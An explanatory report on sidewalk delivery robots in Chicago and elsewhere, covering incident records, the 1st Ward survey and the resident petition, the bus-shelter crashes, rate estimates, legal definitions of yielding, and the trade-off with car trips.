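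Disabled people do not all oppose the robots. During the pandemic, some people in Milton Keynes whose health conditions kept them at home relied on robot deliveries, according to the Open University's *What is the role of urban robotics in an unpredictable world?*. The robots that blocked Tomko's way in Pittsburgh were too low for her to reach, so she could not have used them. A ban would take a useful service from some disabled people, but more robots could make the pavement harder for others to use.

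Raters who compare two clips for a reward model cannot say that they want no robots on the pavement at all. Pollsters could ask people whether they would accept a robot that always left them enough room, and then whether they would accept the ones now on their street. The difference would show how much opposition robots could avoid by leaving people enough room.

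## Incident records and complaints from cities

Chicago's city council has to decide by May 2027 whether delivery robots may stay on its sidewalks. It can draw on crash reports, complaints, a ward survey and the companies' own figures. These records provide only indirect evidence about learned norms, because they rarely show what was controlling the robot.

### The Chicago pilot

In July 2022, Chicago's then mayor, Lori Lightfoot, proposed a pilot in which companies could get two-year permits to run delivery robots on pavements and crossings within set zones (City of Chicago, *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Introduced to City Council*, 2022). The transport department wanted to know whether robots could safely replace vehicle trips "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users", which officials cannot check from a list of injuries.

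Coco's robots appeared in Chicago in late 2024 and Serve's in September 2025. By February 2026 each company had 50 robots there, according to WBEZ Chicago's *What to know about Chicago's delivery robots and the debate over them* (2026). Newspapers still put the total at about 100 in May, although Serve alone was sending out about 75 a day in March, according to WBEZ Chicago's *Inside the debate behind Chicago’s food delivery robots* (2026). No newer count seems to have been published. Serve's robots largely drive themselves, while a person always monitors Coco's remotely. Neither company operated on the South Side in February, but in December CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026) reported that Serve was moving into three neighbourhoods there, with more than 48,000 residents.

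In February, Alderman Daniel La Spata announced that neither company would expand its robot deliveries further in Chicago's 1st Ward, though Coco could stay in its small existing area. The announcement followed an online survey by his office, in which 83.7% of respondents strongly disagreed with expansion. Almost 500 residents replied, according to Block Club Chicago's *Why Many Chicagoans Are Saying No To More Delivery Robots*. An average Chicago ward has about 55,000 people, so fewer than one in 100 took part, and people with strong views were probably the most likely to reply. About 400 residents firmly objected, but the survey is weak evidence about the ward as a whole. The survey also covered expansion, not how robots pass people, so some of the opposition may have had nothing to do with the robots' behavior around people.

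Josh Robertson of Lincoln Park started a petition in summer 2025 to pause Chicago's robot delivery pilot until the city releases its safety findings and holds a hearing. Robertson told CBS News (*Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*) that when the family first encountered a robot, they "instinctively got out of its way". Nobody was hurt, so an injury record would not include the encounter.

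The petition's optional field for describing an incident had over 350 entries on 8 December 2025, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025), and around 850 by mid-February. By early May, the petition had more than 1,000 entries and 4,300 signatures, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her* (2026). If those totals were up to date, about 500 entries arrived in the nine weeks before mid-February and perhaps 150 in the following 12 weeks, even though both bus-shelter crashes happened in the second period. Television stations had covered the petition in November and December, so the number of entries may have depended on publicity as much as on the robots.

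Coco and Serve must report injuries in Chicago, and two city departments review monthly reports from the companies. Since December 2025, residents have also been able to complain about robots through 311, the city's non-emergency line. The city does not appear to have released the monthly reports or a count of the 311 complaints. The most useful official figures are in a Chicago Tribune article, republished by Government Technology as *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*. In 2025 the two companies reported "just a handful" of safety incidents over nearly 30,000 miles of pavement. These included a Coco robot that had to be recovered from a canal in July and three Serve robots that were flipped over in December, one of them during a delivery.

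### Two broken bus shelters

In March 2026 a Serve robot called Nasir smashed the glass of a bus shelter in West Town, and a Coco robot did the same in Old Town two days later. Sources disagree on the date of the first crash, but Sunday 22 March seems more likely than Monday 23 March. The Tribune put it on a Sunday morning, citing the head of a construction firm whose security camera recorded it, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1567* (2026) gives 22 March. Popular Science dates it to 23 March. The Chicago Sun-Times (2026) reports that a widely shared video of the aftermath went up that Monday, which may explain the difference.

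Accounts also conflict on the time of day of the crashes. A later Sun-Times article, republished by GRASP Lab, puts the first at about 4 p.m. and the second at about 8:30 a.m. The Sun-Times may have swapped the two times, because the Tribune puts the first crash in the morning and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1568* (2026) puts the second at about 4 p.m.

Serve said that all three of the robot's sensor systems missed the glass wall at the same time, according to the Chicago Sun-Times' *Delivery robot apologizes in new bus shelter ad after shattering glass* (2026). Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, compared the design to Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes in another. The design works well only if the systems miss different things. Suppose each system misses one pane of glass in 100. If their misses are unrelated, all three will miss the same pane once in a million. If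 they all miss the same panes, such as very clear ones, they will fail together once in 100.

The glass itself was probably the common cause. Vijay Kumar, dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Sun-Times that winter dirt makes shelter glass easier to detect and that rain can make it transparent again. Three working sensors could therefore all miss it. Malakhi Hopkins, a doctoral student in Kumar's laboratory, is working on an ultrasonic sensor. It should help because sound does not pass through glass as light does, whereas another light-based sensor might add much less.

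Serve slowed its robots near bus shelters, improved how its software interprets glass and said it was updating its next generation of hardware. Slowing down is a sensible backup because a robot can use its map to locate a shelter even if it doesn't detect the glass. None of these changes addresses how the robots behave around people.

According to Popular Science, the video shows the robot driving almost halfway past the shelter before suddenly veering into it. The sensor failure explains why the robot did not stop for the glass, but it is still unclear why it turned. It might have been correcting its route or making room for someone. If it was making room, a social norm contributed to the crash, because the robot followed it where it was unsafe to do so.

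Carl Hansen, Coco's head of government relations and safety, said the company's robot crashed when a remote operator tried to get around one of the shelter's posts by going through the shelter. Muted light had made the glass hard for the robot's sensors to detect. Hansen said the cause "was not a sensor malfunction". Some people had suspected a new positioning system trained partly on images from Pokémon Go players, but Coco told Popular Science that the crash had nothing to do with geolocation.

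The operator misjudged the glass, but the route through the bus shelter would have been a poor choice even if there had been no glass. People wait in bus shelters, and a courier with a loaded trolley would normally go round. Coco seems to have recognised this, because it told its operators that robots should never travel through bus shelters, however clear the way looks. It also gave them more training and clearer guidance.

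That instruction could affect learned behaviour later. Coco's researchers have trained a policy on recordings of remote operators. If the glass panel had been missing that day, the robot would have passed through the shelter, and the recording would have looked like an ordinary successful trip. A policy trained on enough such trips could learn to cut through shelters. The instruction should keep these trips out of future recordings, but someone would still have to find and remove any in the old ones.

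### A jam, a bus and two collisions

On 31 August 2026 a runner in Chicago filmed a group of Coco robots crowding the pavement. CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* (2026) reported that residents complained about blocked pavements. Coco apologised and blamed a deployment error that made several robots reroute at once as they left their station, according to ABC7 Los Angeles. The company did not describe a fix. Each robot may have been following a rule that works for a robot on its own, such as waiting for whatever is in front of it to move, but fails when the obstacle is another robot that is also waiting.

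In Tallinn, a Starship robot entered a crossing against a red light on 26 October 2026. A bus driver braked sharply, and up to nine people were injured as standing passengers fell, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). Starship said the robot had misread the signal because of the night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle signals, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. The company routed its robots away from the junction while it investigated. The norm of waiting for green was clear in this case. Measuring the robot's distance from pedestrians would not have captured the harm, because all of the injured people were inside the bus.

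The bus company alleged that the robot had left the scene. Starship replied that its data showed the robot moving to a safe place beside the road and staying there for several minutes. Moving out of the way is useful after a crash, but to a witness it may look like running away, because people in a collision usually stop where others can see them and check whether anyone is hurt.

A similar complaint arose in Jersey City after a delivery robot collided with a cyclist in a bike lane in October 2025. The robot was made by Avride and working for Uber Eats. The cyclist had a concussion and a broken collarbone, according to NJDOT BPRC, New Jersey's bicycle and pedestrian resource centre. The robot appeared to leave at once, until a bystander stopped it. Cortright (2026) reported in *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* that the cyclist plans to sue Uber and the robot company. Nobody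 has published a technical explanation. The robot may have failed to detect the bicycle, misjudged its speed or had no good reason to be in the bike lane.

Another Avride robot bumped into Li Gordon-Washington from behind on a Philadelphia street corner in April 2026, leaving a scratch. Gordon-Washington kicked it, and told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it "kept coming at me, like once or twice more". Avride said the robot had been completing a turn it had already started, and that the company had taken measures, which it did not specify, to make a repeat less likely.

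Of these four cases, the one in Philadelphia is the most likely to involve a norm about people. The robot may not have detected Gordon-Washington, who was wearing dark clothes at about 7:50 p.m., although Avride says its sensors do not depend on light. Or it may have predicted that a person standing at a crossing would move, as a robot might if it learned from recordings in which people usually step aside. In either case, people expect anyone who bumps into someone to stop and back off.

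### Sorting the incidents by cause

The table gives the most likely cause of each incident, based mostly on what the companies have said. The robot may fail to detect something, or it may detect a person but predict their movement badly. It may also detect and predict everything correctly but do something people find unacceptable, which is a failure in the choice of norm. The other two causes are poor coordination between robots and a mistake by a remote operator.

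| Incident | Likeliest cause | Company's response |
|---|---|---|
| Serve robot breaks a bus shelter, Chicago | Perception | Lower speed near shelters, better detection of glass |
| Coco robot breaks a bus shelter, Chicago | Remote operator, in poor light | Shelters off limits, more operator training |
| Coco robots block a pavement, Chicago | Fleet coordination | Apology, no published fix |
| Starship robot crosses on red, Tallinn | Perception | Robots avoid the junction |
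| Avride robot bumps a pedestrian, Philadelphia | Perhaps prediction of people | Unspecified measures |
| Avride robot and cyclist collide, Jersey City | Unknown | No published fix |

None of the six incidents is a confirmed failure of a learned norm, partly because of which incidents get investigated. Broken glass and injured passengers lead to press statements that name a cause, but a robot standing in the wrong place rarely does. The most common complaint in the Chicago petition was obstruction, such as a robot stopping in the middle of a pavement or crossing. A Lincoln Park resident told ABC7 Chicago (*Thousands sign petition to pause robot deliveries*) that several robots sometimes waited outside a restaurant at once and took up much of the pavement. Those robots were probably working as intended. Where to wait is a social norm, so the most frequent complaints may be better evidence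 about norms than the most famous crashes.

According to 404 Media, a Serve robot drove under police tape in Los Angeles in 2022 at the scene of a reported school shooting that turned out to be a hoax. Tape at waist height does not block a low robot, so a planner that checked only for obstacles would have treated the path as clear. Recognizing that the tape means "keep out" requires a rule, suitable training examples or an attentive operator, and it is unclear which was missing.

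Some incidents fit more than one category. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports that a parking attendant at Arizona State University is suing Starship, alleging that one of its robots knocked her down in 2023. The alleged fall could have resulted from a missed detection, a wrong prediction or a planner that left too little room. The robot's logs might show the cause, and a lawsuit is one of the few ways an outsider can get them.

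### One crash in a million miles

After its shelter crash, Coco said its robots had completed more than a million miles of deliveries and had never before hit a structure like that. To see how much this tells us, suppose that crashes happen independently and at a steady rate. The probability of k crashes, when the expected number is λ, is then given by the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

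One crash in a million miles is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.025 to 5.6 crashes per million miles, using the usual 95% range. This range leaves out rates that would make the observed result very surprising. At the lower limit, the chance of seeing at least one crash is only 2.5%, so 1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025, where λ is the true rate per million miles. At the upper limit, the chance of seeing at most one crash is only 2.5%, so e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 0.025. The upper limit is about 220 times the lower limit.

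The figure also counts only collisions with "a structure like this", a category that Coco chose after the crash. It leaves out blocked kerb ramps and collisions with people. People monitored the robots and often steered them, so even a much smaller range would not show how safely a learned policy drives.

A company-wide rate can also hide a higher rate in one city. The Chicago fleets drove 30,000 miles in 2025. If they had driven a hypothetical 20,000 more in 2026 before the crashes, two broken shelters in 50,000 miles would be a rate of 40 per million miles, with a 95% range of about 5 to 144. This estimate is biased upwards because the crashes there prompted the calculation. Still, it shows why a city needs the mileage from its own streets.

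Encounters with people are a better measure of exposure for social norms than miles. Suppose two robots each travel 1,000 miles and each draw ten complaints. If the first meets two people per mile and the second meets 50, the first draws five complaints per 1,000 encounters and the second draws 0.2. The second robot is far better at dealing with people, but their complaints per mile are identical. Companies could count encounters using the sensors that their robots already use to detect pedestrians.

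### Why the petition cannot supply a rate

Dividing the petition's 1,000 entries by the 30,000 miles that the companies reported does not give a reliable incident rate. The result would be one incident every 30 miles, but the miles are from 2025 and many of the entries are from 2026. Some entries are not incidents, since the petition's organisers noted that people had used the entry field to express concerns about surveillance. The field is also on a page that asks readers to help pause the robots (No Sidewalk Bots, *Chicago sidewalks are for people, not delivery robots*, 2025), so people who had pleasant encounters had little reason to fill it in.

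The same event can also appear in several places. Anthony Jonas told CBS News about turning a corner, stumbling over a robot and hitting an eyelid on its visibility flag, which required stitches. The Tribune described a 33-year-old who tripped over a Serve robot while trying to catch a bus and also needed stitches. These may be the same accident. Jonas signed the petition, and Serve processed a claim for the person in the Tribune's article, so one fall could be in the petition, the company's files and the city's records. Serve's representative said the person "simply walked away" with no visible marks, so the company and the injured person might disagree about whether to count it as an injury.

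Many other incidents go unreported. Gordon-Washington made ten phone calls over about half a day to find someone who would record the bump in Philadelphia. State officials said it was the first such report in Pennsylvania, though Avride's robots had been operating in Philadelphia only since March. The petition therefore overcounts incidents in some ways and undercounts them in others, and we can't tell from the total which error is larger.

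Matching individual reports across two lists could help estimate the total number of collisions. If one list has 200 collisions, another has 100, and 20 appear on both, then the second list includes a tenth of the collisions on the first, and a simple estimate of the true total is 200 × 100 / 20, or 1,000. This method assumes that the lists are independent, but in Chicago they are not, because the petition's organisers urge people to complain to 311 as well. That would increase the overlap and make the estimate too low. The estimate would still be more informative than either list alone, but researchers would need the dates and places of the incidents, which the city has not released.

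Chicago has published better complaint data for electric scooters than for robots. Midway through its 2020 scooter pilot, the city reported 237 complaints to 311 in two months, or 0.57 a day for every 1,000 scooters, according to the City of Chicago's *Chicago 2020 E-scooter Pilot* (2020). Officials checked the complaints and found that only 151 described a breach of the rules. For the previous year's pilot, they had used detailed ridership data and injury reports from hospitals. At the 2020 scooter rate, 100 robots would produce one complaint about every 18 days. If the city published the equivalent figure for robots, residents could see whether they attract more complaints than scooters did.

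Even then, 311 data would have limits. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Finds Lack of Clarity, Transparency in the 311 Request Process* (February 2026) criticised how the service handles requests in general. Using more of the robots' video to check complaints would raise a different problem, because two class actions accuse Coco and Serve of illegally collecting biometric information (CBS News, *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve*, 2026).

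### What the law means by "yield"

Several places legally require robots to yield, but the wording leaves a lot for engineers to decide. In Washington, D.C., the Council's *Operation of a personal delivery device* gives a delivery robot the same obligations and rights of way as a pedestrian, except that it must yield to traffic. If "traffic" includes people on foot, the robot must always yield to them on a pavement, but if it means only vehicles, they have equal rights of way and neither has to yield.

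The City of Auburn, in Washington state, is clearer, listing failure to yield to pedestrians as an example of endangering people. It also bars robots from school zones while children are present and from pavements less than 5 feet (1.52 metres) wide, which would narrowly rule out the 1.5-metre pavement described at the start.

Neither law defines what a robot must do to yield. On a road, a driver yields by letting someone else go first through a junction, but there is no junction when a robot and a pedestrian meet head-on on a pavement. A robot that stops in the middle has let the pedestrian go first, but the pedestrian still has to walk round it, and someone in a wheelchair may be unable to. Neither law sets a minimum distance or time gap either, so it is unclear whether a robot that crosses 1.5 seconds ahead of a walker has yielded. Researchers on the Arizona campus would have classed that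 as a dangerous conflict.

A city could define yielding by its effect on the pedestrian. For example, it could require a robot to leave a fixed width of pavement clear whenever it stops, or to move so that people rarely have to change speed or direction. The first rule would be easy to check. The second is closer to the norm and to the counterfactual perturbation that some researchers measure, but enforcing it would require estimating where each person would have walked without the robot. NJDOT BPRC lists unclear expectations about robot behavior and inconsistent incident reporting among the gaps in current policy.

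Reporting duties also vary. Companies in Pennsylvania must report an incident to the state transport department within 24 hours, and the department can suspend or revoke their authorisation. Avride reported the bump in Philadelphia, but it does not publish totals for incidents or complaints. Chicago requires permit holders to report injuries. No US federal agency appears to keep a count of incidents. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a slow robot that travels mainly on pavements is not a motor vehicle under the law it enforces.

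Some cities restrict robots rather than specify how they should behave around people. Toronto banned delivery robots from pavements and bike lanes in 2021. San Francisco Public Works requires a human operator to stay within 30 feet (9 metres) of a robot during testing and bars tests on the streets where the most serious injuries occur. A nearby operator can step in quickly, but the test then shows only how well the robot performs with an attendant.

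### The case for replacing cars

The operators' best argument is that their robots replace cars and trucks. Kashani told the Sun-Times that each robot delivery saves a car trip. Alex Nelson, who manages Serve's Chicago fleet, asked WBEZ whether people who want no robots are happy for the same burrito to arrive in a car or truck.

A car is far more dangerous than a robot. A two-ton car at 25 miles per hour has more than 600 times the kinetic energy of a 150-pound robot at 5 miles per hour. None of the incidents described above killed anyone, but a car that drove into a bus shelter could easily have done so. A city that counted only the harm done by robots would leave out the lives that fewer car trips might save.

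But a robot does not always replace a car. The same meal might otherwise have arrived by bicycle, or the customer might have walked to the restaurant or eaten at home. Chicago has a courier company, Cut Cats, whose staff are cyclists, and one of its dispatchers told WBEZ that robots could eventually become a threat to its business. If q is the share of robot trips that replace a car trip, H is the average harm from a car trip and h is the average harm from a robot trip, robots reduce harm overall when

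q × H > h

If a car trip does five times as much harm as a robot trip, robots need to replace a car on more than one trip in five to reduce total harm. A full calculation would also subtract the harm from any bicycle or walking trips that robots replace, and add the harm from vans sent to rescue stuck robots. The companies have not published q, and outsiders cannot estimate h without the missing incident rates. The companies could estimate q by checking how food platforms deliver similar orders, over similar distances, on days when no robots are available.

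The benefits and drawbacks also affect different people. Fewer car trips would mostly help people on the road and at crossings, while the robots take up space that pedestrians already use. The council has to decide how much inconvenience on the pavement to accept in return for a safer road.
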